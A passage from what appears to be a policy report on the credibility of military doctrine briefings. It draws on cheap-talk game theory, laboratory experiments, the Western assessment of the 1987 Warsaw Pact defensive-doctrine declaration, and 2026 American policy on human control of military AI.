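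### How much a biased speaker can convey

Rivals usually agree on something, if only that neither wants an accidental war, whereas the charge as stated so far assumes that their interests conflict completely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where interests partly overlap. One party, the speaker, knows a fact that matters to both, and the other has to act on it. The speaker can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

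The simplest version of their model gives exact numbers. Let the truth $m$ be how tightly people control a state's weapons, on a scale from 0 (machines decide everything) to 1 (people approve everything), with every value equally likely at the start. The listener chooses how far to relax, $y$, and wants it to match the truth, so its loss is $(y-m)^2$. The speaker wants the listener to relax a little more than the facts justify, by an amount $b$, so its loss is $(y-m-b)^2$. The largest number of distinct messages that can carry information is the largest $N$ for which

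$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

| Bias $b$ | Messages | Dividing points on the scale | What the listener concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.25 or more | No informative ones | None | 0.50, whatever the speaker says |

At each dividing point, a speaker does equally well with either message. With $b = 0.1$, a state whose true level of control is 0.30 wants the listener to believe 0.40. The modest message leads the listener to believe 0.15 and the flattering one 0.65, so both miss by 0.25. A state with slightly looser control therefore prefers the modest message, and one with slightly tighter control prefers the flattering one, so neither has a reason to lie. The messages stop carrying information at $b = 0.25$, because even a state at the bottom of the scale would be as happy for the listener to believe 0.5 as 0. With any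 more bias, it would always choose the flattering message.

Each range is $4b$ wider than the one below it, so the most flattering message is also the vaguest. With a bias of only 0.05, the top message covers 0.47 to 1, more than half the scale. This may help explain why reassuring doctrines are so often vague, as they were at the 1991 seminar.

Between rivals, the bias $b$ is how much more harmless a state wants to look than it is, and it varies with the subject. A state that is considering a first strike has a very large bias on that subject. Its bias may be small when it describes how its patrol drones behave after losing contact with their operators, because a rival that wrongly expected the drones to turn back could easily collide with them. The same briefing could therefore give listeners information about the drones but none about first strikes. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general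 result that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

Their model assumes that the listener knows $b$. Rivals mostly argue about $b$, because a government that knew how much another stood to gain from deceiving it would already know most of what it wanted to learn about the other's intentions. The model also covers only one issue. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* draws on work showing that talk about several issues at once can inform a listener when talk about any one of them could not. For example, a state can answer "very" every time it is asked how tightly it controls one of its AI systems. If its rival asks it to rank the systems by how tightly it controls them, it cannot put them all first, so the ranking may be informative.

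Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, finds that a speaker's messages can become less informative when the listener has some information of its own. A plausible reason is that a speaker who expects the listener to discount the message is less afraid of overstating its case. American analysts with excellent satellite pictures might then hear a less candid briefing than analysts without them, although they would probably still know more overall.

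### How a claim can make later conduct easier to read

Listeners can keep judging a briefing's claims after it ends. An analyst who puts the chance that a rival requires human approval for every strike at 0.40 can revise that figure as evidence comes in. Under Bayes' rule, the revised figure is 0.40 times the chance of seeing the evidence if the requirement is real, divided by the overall chance of seeing it. In these examples, a state that has the requirement always says so.

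| What the analyst learns | Chance if the rule is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that every deceiver would make | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A claim that a deceiver would make 30% of the time | 1 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| A claim that every deceiver would make, then an exercise that fits it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A more specific claim that every deceiver would make, then an exercise that fits it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

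The top row illustrates the cheap-talk objection numerically. If deceivers sometimes don't make the claim, perhaps because they fear exposure, then the claim carries information, and hearing it raises belief to 0.69.

In the last two rows, the briefing alone doesn't change belief, but the exercise does. The general claim is that people approve every strike. An army without such a rule would still put on an exercise that fits this claim half the time, since there are usually officers near the screens. The more specific claim might be that an officer of a certain rank confirms each target on a separate channel, and that the system stops if no confirmation arrives. An army that doesn't work this way would produce that pattern, by accident or by staging it, only 20% of the time. If the exercise fits the specific claim, belief rises to 0.75. If it doesn't, belief falls to about 0.08, compared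 with 0.12 when an exercise doesn't fit the general claim.

The best argument for doctrine briefings is probably that the speaker can tell listeners what to look for, even if they don't believe him. Without the briefing, an analyst watching a military exercise might not know that a pause before each strike meant anything.

If the rival starts to stage the procedure whenever it thinks someone is watching, and succeeds 80% of the time, the specific claim leaves belief at 0.43, hardly higher than where it began. Staging does take training time, though, so the talk has at least made a deceiver give some up. A suspicious analyst will also update less. For an analyst who starts at 0.05, a matching exercise after the specific claim raises belief only to 0.19, which would persuade few general staffs to change a war plan.

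### When rivals have reason to be candid

*Arms Races and Negotiations*, a 2004 paper by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, answers the charge more directly with a model in which two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Most governments would prefer that neither built it, but would build it if they expected the other to. A few would build it regardless. Each government knows its own preferences but only the probabilities of the other's.

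Without talk, even a small chance of meeting an aggressive government can start an arms race. Suppose that being caught without the weapon costs a government 10, and that having it alone is worth 0.4. Building it costs between 0 and 8, depending on the government, with every figure equally likely. The 5% of governments whose cost is below 0.4 always build. The others now have to allow for a 5% chance of losing 10, so governments with costs up to 0.88 build too, which makes 11%. The danger to the rest has grown, and the share rises to 18%, 27% and 37%, and then on until everyone builds. All of them, even the aggressive ones, would have been better off if neither side had built. Baliga and Sjöström show that the spiral runs to the end whenever costs satisfy

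$$F(c)\,d \ge c \quad \text{for every possible cost } c,$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of governments with costs up to $c$ and $d$ is the loss from being caught unarmed.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government announce, at no cost, that it is a dove or a hawk. They found an equilibrium in which governments with middling costs say "hawk", even though every government wants the other to stay unarmed and so would be expected to say "dove". If both say "hawk", neither builds weapons. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones don't build.

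The middling governments say "hawk" because they care most about matching what the other side does. This gets them into more arms races, but nobody catches them unprepared. Peaceful governments say "dove" because saying "hawk" would get them into too many arms races. Aggressive ones also say "dove", hoping to catch a peaceful government unarmed. The spiral stops because the governments that would have been next to arm out of fear have identified themselves as hawks, so two governments that both say "dove" know they are not dealing with one of them.

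With the costs given above, two free messages raise the chance that neither government builds from zero to about 44% in the model. If the weapon is worth so little that only 1% of governments would always build it, the chance is about 65%. It reaches 90% only when about one government in 2,000 would always build it.

It also depends on several other conditions, which bear directly on doctrine briefings:

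- Both governments must prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. If each would arm even when sure that the other would not, talk is useless.
- Striking first must not bring a large advantage, or the model does not apply to decisions about war.
- The problem has to be uncertainty about motives. Baliga and Sjöström say that cheap talk cannot solve the problem of a faulty warning system, which rules out some of the dangers of AI in early warning.
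- Both sides must take the messages seriously. In every model of this kind there is also an equilibrium in which they ignore them, and the exchanges at the 2016 seminar look a lot like it.

In this model, the most and least dangerous governments send the same peaceful message, so the message does not expose an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both. They count Churchill's proposal that Britain and Germany pause battleship building in 1913 as a sincere offer, which Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to keep the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström also quote a 1999 newsletter warning that Pakistan could make a catastrophic miscalculation unless it understood India's defence doctrine more clearly. If the newsletter was right about India's intentions, a briefing should help most in this case.

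Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's 1996 article *Cheap Talk* explains the role of shared interests more generally. A statement of intent is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A ship's captain who radios that he will turn to starboard meets both conditions, because he would gain nothing from misleading the other ship. For most governments, "We will not arm if you do not" is self-committing but not self-signalling, since even a government that is about to arm wants its rival to believe the promise. The closer a briefing comes to meeting both conditions, the more its listeners can rely on it.

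Reputation gives a state another reason to be honest. In Anne Sartori's account, a state caught bluffing has trouble persuading anyone the next time, so a state may prefer to save its credibility for disputes that matter more. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011) summarises her study of militarised disputes between 1816 and 1993, which found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind only when the state had already built credibility by using force. This suggests that talk alone was not enough. Reputation would also be hard to build at doctrine seminars, because they are five years apart and listeners can seldom establish that a speaker lied.

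Statements that the listener does not want to hear can be more credible. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, notes that a threatened state can do more than give in or stand firm. For example, it can mobilise or try to drain the other side's resources. A threat can therefore bring trouble on the speaker even if making it carries no direct penalty, so a state that does not mean it has some reason to keep quiet. Trager concludes that such statements can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. He also finds that a state that does intend to fight may choose not to say so, even though saying so would avoid a war.

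The same reasoning suggests that admissions in a briefing are better evidence than assurances. A general who concedes that his air-defence system can fire without human approval when many missiles arrive at once gives his rivals a reason to plan against it, so he is unlikely to have invented the claim. Listeners at a doctrine seminar would do well to note such admissions and discount most of the rest.

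A weak state can be safer keeping silent about its weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström model a small country that may or may not have dangerous weapons, and find that ambiguity can substitute for building them. The country needs the weapons less if its rival cannot be sure it lacks them, though ambiguity does not always protect it from attack. Pressing such a country to brief candidly might therefore give it a reason to arm.

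### What experiments and games found

Real crises are poor tests of these ideas. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, observes that the effect of a costly signal is almost always mixed with other influences. The same is true of talk, since governments rarely threaten or reassure anyone without also moving troops. Researchers have therefore tried to isolate the effect of talk in laboratory experiments.

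Tingley and Walter's experiment was a particularly hard test of cheap talk because the players' interests were opposed. Students played defenders or challengers for real money. Each defender faced eight challengers in turn, each of whom could see how the defender had treated the earlier ones. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight. The others were weak and earned 160 points for giving way to a challenge but only 70 for fighting. After five repetitions, the experimenters let defenders tell each challenger privately whether they would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so a defender lost nothing by breaking its word, and in theory the message should have had no effect.

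Defenders threatened to fight in 91% of cases. First challengers entered 83% of the time without messages, but only 38% of the time after a threat. Weak defenders were also more likely to fight the first challenger after threatening to, by about 16 percentage points on average, although this result was borderline with only 16 defenders. After the second challenger, threats no longer deterred entry, and in the later rounds challengers who received a threat were slightly more likely to enter. Tingley and Walter think that players relied on words until they had past behavior to judge by.

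This is decent evidence that people react to free statements more than the models predict, but it is weaker evidence about governments. There were few players, all of them students, and they all played without messages before playing with them. The messages were also threats, whereas a doctrine briefing mostly offers reassurance. The finding about early rounds is still suggestive. By 2016 Russia and the NATO countries had decades of one another's conduct to go by. The three main military powers have seen very little of how the others control AI in combat, so a briefing on that subject would be more like a message in the first round.

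Earlier experiments had mostly supported the theorists. In Tingley and Walter's survey of them, costless messages helped players who already had an interest in cooperating, but did little or nothing when interests conflicted. In one bargaining experiment, liars gained in the short run, but the other players punished them later.

An experiment on promises suggests why talk sometimes works anyway. *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, by Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, compared free messages with ones that players had to pay for. Some players did best by cooperating with others like themselves, while others did not want to cooperate at all. In theory, the second group would copy the cooperative players' free message, but about half of them didn't, apparently because they disliked making promises they would break. In the Bayesian example above, a claim that half of all deceivers refuse to make would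 raise belief from 0.40 to 0.57. A paid message was more persuasive than a free one, but cooperative players sent free messages more often and ended up better off with them.

It would be risky to assume that half of all governments share this reluctance to lie. An officer giving a briefing is usually reading a text that others wrote, and may not know whether it is true. Still, the reluctance is one reason to prefer live questions to a written exchange, since an official who dislikes lying may become noticeably vague when answering.

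Quek's experiments on the four kinds of costly signal offer less support for low-cost gestures. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Only with reducible costs did even a small cost help. Adding a modest expense to a briefing, such as a longer visit or a more senior speaker, would therefore probably make little difference. A state might do better to put up something it gets back if it keeps its word.

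In the spring of 1986, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that works largely on defence, ran two political-military games about a US-Soviet crisis. They tested whether confidence-building measures would help players make crucial distinctions, make no difference, or do more harm than good. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) found no evidence that the measures could reduce the risk of miscalculation or misunderstanding, though they did not seem to make misunderstandings worse either. The players mostly concentrated on their own beliefs and ignored evidence about the other side's intentions.

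Two games are a small sample and cannot show what the measures would do in peacetime, when a staff has months to compare a briefing with an exercise. But the players' behaviour is a problem for every model in this section, because each depends on a listener who pays attention. If officers have already made up their minds when a crisis starts, a briefing has to influence them well before then.

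## How the West tested the Soviet claim of a defensive doctrine

On 29 May 1987 the leaders of the seven Warsaw Pact states, meeting in Berlin, declared that their military doctrine was "strictly defensive in nature". Over the next three years, Western officers and analysts compared this claim with Soviet exercises, military journals and eventually troop withdrawals. This was probably the most thorough and best-recorded test of a declared doctrine by the rival it was meant to reassure.

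### The declaration of May 1987

Ott (1987) sent the text to the United Nations on behalf of East Germany in *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*. The seven leaders promised never to start military action unless they were attacked and never to use nuclear weapons first. They said they claimed no other state's territory and would keep no more forces than defence required.

A government planning an attack could have signed all of this. The leaders also weakened their claim by presenting it as nothing new. In the communiqué from the same meeting they "reiterate" that their doctrine is defensive, and in the declaration they say socialist states have never looked to war to solve international problems. Anyone who remembered Soviet tanks in Prague in 1968 had to conclude either that this was untrue or that the leaders meant something unusual by "defensive".

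Other parts of the text were more specific. The leaders wanted to cut forces in Europe until neither alliance could mount a surprise attack or "offensive operations in general". They accepted on-site inspection and said that whichever side was ahead in a category of weapons should cut more. NATO could later hold them to that standard. In the same text, the leaders proposed comparing doctrines and offered to start the talks before the end of 1987.

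Nine days before the declaration, Fritz Streletz, a senior East German general, described the new doctrine in an internal letter to his country's leader, Erich Honecker. *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (Streletz, 1987) listed the same pledges on attack, nuclear weapons and territory that the declaration soon made public. This is only weak evidence that the pledges were sincere, because Streletz was describing a text that Honecker was about to sign.

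### Two meanings of one word

The Soviet claim was hard to test partly because the Soviets and Americans used the word "doctrine" differently. Kipp (1990), in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, explains that Soviet writers divided doctrine into a political side and a military-technical side. The Communist Party decided the political side, which covered who might start a war, how likely it was and what it would be about. The military-technical side covered how to equip and train the forces and how they would fight. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff used "doctrine" only for the principles that guide forces in action, which fall within the Soviet military-technical side.

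A Soviet general could therefore say in good faith that his doctrine was defensive, meaning that his government would not start a war, even though his army trained to win one by attacking. An American officer listening to him would think of field manuals and war plans, which favoured the offensive, and conclude that the general was lying. Kipp, who worked for the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, describes other confusions. Some Western analysts equated Soviet doctrine with NATO's defence policy and posture, while others tried to strip away the propaganda to find an "operational doctrine" underneath.

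William Scott, a retired air force colonel who had served twice as an attaché in Moscow, traced how Soviet textbooks described the doctrine in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (1988). The Soviet officers' handbook of 1971 called it offensive. In 1981, four years before Gorbachev took power, the editors of an Academy of Sciences book changed the word to "defensive" in a new edition. A 1986 textbook still stressed strategic offensive operations. In a 1987 book for officers, the contradiction was resolved with the explanation that only the political side of the doctrine was defensive.

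Under Marxist-Leninist theory, a socialist state could fight only just wars, and just wars were defensive by definition. Scott points out that by this reasoning neither the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 nor the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan had been offensive. If no Soviet war could count as offensive, NATO could not use the claim of a defensive doctrine to predict what the Soviet army would do.

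The analyst Peer Lange, whom Kipp discusses, concluded that East and West should discuss threat assessments, meaning what each side believed the other might do and why, instead of basing their talks on Soviet categories. This was sensible, since officers can explain what they fear without first agreeing on a definition of doctrine.

### Propaganda, real change, or wait and see

Western analysts had largely agreed about Soviet doctrine before Gorbachev, but the declaration divided them. Cox (1990), in *Soviet and New Thinking*, a study written at the US Army War College, sorts them into positivists, cynics and skeptics.

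The positivists thought the new Soviet leaders saw the world differently and were taking control of defence policy away from the generals. They could point out that Gorbachev had replaced ten of the sixteen deputy defence ministers and promoted Yazov over some 50 more senior officers. He also took advice from civilian institutes, so the General Staff was no longer his only source of military analysis.

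The more extreme cynics called the doctrine propaganda meant to lull the West. Scott was close to this view and used the Russian word *pokazukha*, "for show". He noted that foreign subscribers could no longer get two of the main Soviet military journals, despite the policy of openness.

Cox describes a more thoughtful form of cynicism, based on Soviet history. In the 1920s, and again after the Second World War, Moscow had shrunk its army, put the money into industry and then built a more modern force. On this view, it might need another such pause because precision weapons and better electronics were on the way. This argument is hard to answer. If it is right, a patient aggressor would also have made the cuts of 1988, so they were weak evidence that Soviet doctrine was defensive.

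The skeptics accepted that something had changed but doubted that it would make Europe safer, because Soviet civilians and officers supported reform for different reasons. The civilians wanted to reduce the army's role permanently, while the officers wanted time to develop better weapons. Kipp also describes Western observers who were hopeful but waited for the Soviets to act on the declaration.

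When George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, some of his officials shared these doubts. According to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, they thought Gorbachev was scheming to divide the United States from West Germany. They feared that Soviet cuts would encourage West Germans to oppose the new short-range nuclear missiles that Washington wanted.

### What observers checked

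Soviet military writing was the easiest evidence to collect, and it was not very reassuring. Within three months of the declaration, its Soviet interpreters disagreed in print. In 1987 Yazov wrote that defence was now the basic way to repel aggression, but that it was "impossible to destroy an aggressor by defense alone", so Soviet forces would then have to launch a decisive offensive. That August, Andrei Kokoshin, a civilian analyst, said in *Pravda* that the forces would rely mainly on defensive operations.

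NATO worried that an army able to carry out Yazov's counteroffensive could mobilise in secret, skip the defensive phase and begin with the attack. General Salmanov gave it more reason to worry in December 1988 with an article in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. He wanted Soviet forces to answer an attack with massed long-range fire before the enemy's second wave arrived, and he wanted officers to study how to seize superiority in firepower and in the air at the very start of a war. Kipp thought that with such weapons the switch from defence to offence could be "almost instantaneous".

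Hines and Mahoney (1991), in *Defense and Counteroffensive Under the New Soviet Military Doctrine*, studied the same journal with more specific questions in mind. They asked how the army would use its reserves and firepower, how far it would hold fixed positions or manoeuvre, and whether Soviet strategy for the opening period of a war was unambiguously defensive. They found that the discussion of the counteroffensive that would follow was vague and indeterminate.

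Kokoshin and Valentin Larionov, a retired general, offered a more useful approach. They ranked four kinds of force by their ability to attack: one built for the offensive, one built for a large counteroffensive, one capable only of a limited counterstroke, and one that could not attack at all. On that scale, Yazov's army of 1987 had at best reached the counteroffensive stage, and a foreign analyst could ask what it would have to give up to reach the next one.

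Exercises began to change about a year after the declaration. According to Cox, Soviet training emphasised the offensive until around 1988. After that, Warsaw Pact exercises opened with about three weeks of defence before the counteroffensive. Marshal Akhromeyev explained publicly that the army would hold for about 20 days while diplomats tried to negotiate peace.

In July 1988 Akhromeyev conceded to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American association, that the Soviet military had regarded the offensive as its main method of warfare. He said it had modified its strategy because of Western concerns. His account was more believable than the declaration of a defensive doctrine because it included an admission.

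The Soviet Union shifted towards defence for military reasons as well as to reassure the West. Its officers had been writing about strategic defence since 1979. Their model was the battle of Kursk in 1943, where the Red Army prepared deep defences, wore down a German attack and then counterattacked. By the mid-1980s some of them thought that accurate long-range weapons could stop massed tanks. An army that moves towards defence for military reasons is perhaps more likely to stay there, but the move is weaker evidence of its government's intentions.

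### When doctrine and posture disagree

The changes in Soviet words and in Soviet forces did not happen at the same time.

| When | What Soviet officials wrote or said | What the forces did |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | The officers' handbook called the doctrine offensive | Prepared to carry a war straight into enemy territory |
| 1981 | A revised textbook called it defensive | Tried out a new mobile group for deep attacks in the exercise Zapad-81 |
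| 1987 | Pact leaders declared it strictly defensive | Continued to train mainly for the offensive |
| 1988 | Akhromeyev said the army would defend first | Began to open exercises with about three weeks of defence |
| 1988–89 | Gorbachev announced large cuts | Completed about half the withdrawals from Eastern Europe by September 1989 |

The political scientist Harald Müller told the 2001 Vienna seminar that a contradiction between doctrine and posture is itself important information (Müller 2001, *Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area*). If a state professes a defensive doctrine but keeps an offensive posture, others will suspect deceit and plan their own defence accordingly. If it professes an offensive doctrine without the forces to carry it out, it is bluffing. Its neighbours should then ask what it is afraid of, and patient diplomacy may help. In Müller's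 view, the Soviet reputation for seeking superiority prevented real cooperation until Moscow had credibly changed both its doctrine and its posture.

It is less clear what a listener should infer from a particular contradiction. Scott inferred deceit from the gap of the 1980s, but part of that gap came from the two meanings of "doctrine". After 1987, part of it may also have been delay, since a government can issue a declaration quickly but needs years to disband tank divisions. A Western analyst in 1987 could not have told delay from deceit, because the evidence that distinguished them came later, when the gap began to close.

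### The cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for NATO to do the same. He said that Soviet forces in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would lose 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks and six tank divisions. They would also lose their assault-crossing units, which get an attacking army over rivers. Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's, as RRCHNM points out.

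Gorbachev gave up some of the units that NATO feared most, stationed where they could have attacked it. If he had only wanted to save money for a better army, as the cynics argued, he could have disbanded poorly equipped divisions at home instead.

Five days after the speech, the American mission to NATO sponsored a seminar at which analysts worked through the consequences of the cuts he had announced. Petersen (1992), in *Emerging Soviet Views*, reports their finding that the General Staff, on its own assumptions, would still believe it could launch a strategic offensive after the cuts without first moving many more combat troops forward. The forces already in Eastern Europe would attack first, and others would drive from the western Soviet Union to join the battle already under way in West Germany. The General Staff Academy taught this long march and regularly rehearsed it on paper.

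Petersen's account deserves weight because he was the senior Sovietologist in a Pentagon policy office, but it was a Western reconstruction of Soviet calculations, made before the withdrawals had begun. He also says the Soviet military would need adequate warning time to prepare such an attack.

In February 1989, the CIA's secret estimate *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) covered the Pact's forces and doctrine together. Later that year, American intelligence analysts drew up a scorecard of the Soviet cuts in Eastern Europe, which RRCHNM has put online. For each kind of equipment, it listed how much the Soviet army had there at the start of the year, how much it had promised to remove, how much it claimed to have removed by August, and how much the analysts thought it had removed by 1 September. They estimated that the army was about halfway through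 the promised cuts and had removed up to 2,800 tanks and 180 combat aircraft.

By the spring of 1990, American analysts were confident that the cuts had reduced the danger. The National Intelligence Council's April memorandum, *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact Soviet Union* (1990; copy held by the online archive World History Commons), judges that the forward units had lost combat potential and that Soviet planners knew they would now need substantially larger forces from home to sustain an offensive. In September 1989, the analysts had estimated that NATO would have 40 to 50 days' warning of an attack by four fronts (Soviet army groups).

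Petersen's finding seems to conflict with this, but the two can mostly be reconciled. He described what the General Staff would believe about starting an offensive, shortly after the announcement. The intelligence analysts described what it would need to sustain one, after half the withdrawals had taken place.

The analysts based their estimate of 40 to 50 days of warning on "these military changes alone", so the declared doctrine added nothing to it. They thought political changes in Eastern Europe would probably lengthen the warning.

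Kipp worried that people were counting the wrong things. The Pact had almost twelve times as many short-range missile launchers in Europe as NATO. He argued that if both sides reduced their troops but kept such weapons, the balance could become less stable, because reinforcements would matter more and missiles could destroy them on the way.

### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

Intelligence analysts and political leaders may judge a rival by different evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of which evidence they use. The first is that they look for actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. The second is that they look at military capabilities. The third, her own "selective attention" thesis, is that what they notice depends on their beliefs and on the organisation they work for.

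She tested these explanations on American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. It reports strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations.

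In Keren Yarhi-Milo's account, intelligence services concentrate on a rival's weapons because they have spent years learning to count them. The 1989 warning estimate fits this well. Leaders rely more on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, particularly from meeting the other side's leaders in person. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, she says leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations and are reluctant to use abstract evidence, such as weapons inventories and the contents of doctrinal manuals.

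A published doctrine therefore suits neither audience, because it is not vivid enough to impress a president and is too easy to issue to impress an analyst. A general who explains it in person makes a more vivid impression, which favours live briefings, but the people in the room are usually officers and officials rather than heads of government. A vivid impression can also be wrong. Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves aside whether the observers judged their adversaries' intentions correctly, so her findings show what persuades leaders, not what should persuade them.

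She also expects people who already distrust a rival to explain away even gestures that require sacrifice, as deception or a way to save money. Both explanations were common among the cynics in 1988. Under Bayes' rule, such people would revise their views at least a little, but she allows that some decision-makers may not revise them at all.

### What the words added

The simplest explanation is that Soviet declarations of a defensive doctrine merely accompanied the force cuts. American analysts calculated NATO's warning time without using the declarations, Soviet officers had begun to study defence long before 1987, and the Soviet economy needed relief from military spending anyway. This explanation seems right for intelligence assessments of what Soviet forces could do.

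It is less convincing for judgements about intentions. Nikita Khrushchev had also reduced Soviet forces, in the late 1950s, while boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages. Kipp says that the boasts obscured an already difficult assessment, and Western fears of a Soviet lead in missiles grew. Gorbachev made his cuts after a year and a half of statements that Soviet forces should be unable to mount a surprise attack, so Western observers could compare that explanation with the units that left. The comparison between the two cases is imperfect because the West had no on-site inspections in the 1950s.

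The declaration also gave negotiators a standard. *Redefined Soviet military doctrine in perspective* notes that when NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks on conventional forces in March 1989, their mandate was to reduce the imbalances that most favoured deep attacks. In 1987, the Pact leaders had said they wanted something close to this. NATO had its own reasons for wanting these reductions, but it could now cite the Pact's declaration when arguing for them.

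Admissions like Akhromeyev's may have helped more than any general statement. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that a radar station near Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty limiting missile defences, and that the war in Afghanistan had broken Soviet law and norms of behaviour.

The remaining possibility is that the declaration committed Soviet officials at home, and there are signs that it did. Civilians used the new doctrine to argue about strategy, which had been left to officers, and Yazov led the officers who argued back. The Pact's defence ministers discussed how to adapt their armies' training to it. Stoecker (1988), in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, suspected that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers lacked enthusiasm, partly because they worried about defending their own countries.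 Officers probably would not have resisted the doctrine if they had expected it to have no effect.

But the wording was loose enough for the Soviets to evade. Cox thought that "reasonable sufficiency", the official standard for the size of the forces, would stay vague because Gorbachev could then use it to justify almost any decision. He also noticed that officers now used "unilateral restructuring" for what they had once called force modernisation. The declaration probably strengthened the reformers in an argument they were already having, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

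### How far one case can go

In April 1985 the Warsaw Pact's leaders renewed their alliance for thirty years. Kramer recounts in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* that it lasted only six, because the political changes of 1989 and 1990 in Eastern Europe had made it obsolete. They also made a Soviet offensive harder. By early 1990, Soviet troops attacking the West would have had to cross Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose new governments were unlikely to help them. NATO therefore had less to fear whether or not Soviet generals believed in the defensive doctrine, and nobody can now separate the doctrine's effect from that of the revolutions.

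The Soviet government also seems to have meant what it said and was willing to make sacrifices to be believed. The case can show how hard it is for such a government to convince a rival, but it provides almost no evidence of how well a rival would detect a lie.

The evidence is fairly strong that a formal declaration by seven heads of party, repeated for eighteen months, did not persuade most of the professionals whose job was to assess the threat. Many of them still had doubts after the cuts began. The evidence that the declaration helped them know what to look for is weaker, but good enough to take seriously. It depends on conditions that were unusual in the Cold War: inspectors could visit, officers argued with civilians in journals that foreigners could read, and tanks were large enough to count.

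## What the United States, China and Russia say about human control of military AI

A briefing on military AI would probably open with principles, chiefly that people stay in control of the weapons. U.S., Chinese and Russian officials have all publicly endorsed human control or judgment, so a listener would learn nothing new from that principle alone. It is much harder to find out what each government requires the people in control to do.

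Western officers had similar trouble with the Soviet use of "doctrine", but they could at least count Soviet tanks. Satellite photographs show very little about a rule on who may fire a weapon, so the rule's exact wording matters more.

### American policy is being rewritten

The main American text is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not guarantee human control.

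*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), published by the American law and policy site Just Security, explains that the directive sorts weapons by what they can do without a person. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between these and fully autonomous weapons, because they can act alone while a person watches and can stop them. The directive bans none of the three. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, but points out that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

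"Appropriate" has no formal definition. In 2016 the American mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates.

Three developments in 2026 have made American policy harder for outsiders to read. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

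When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The chapter and the official's answer can both be true, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, so a rival's planner would have to guess.

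In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). The same order replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI in ways that removed people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Congress had separately written into the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

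On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would protect human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them.

American diplomacy has also changed. The United States voted for United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against one. An American general who only recited the 2023 directive to Chinese officers would therefore leave out most of what they wanted to know.

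### China's broad principle and narrow ban

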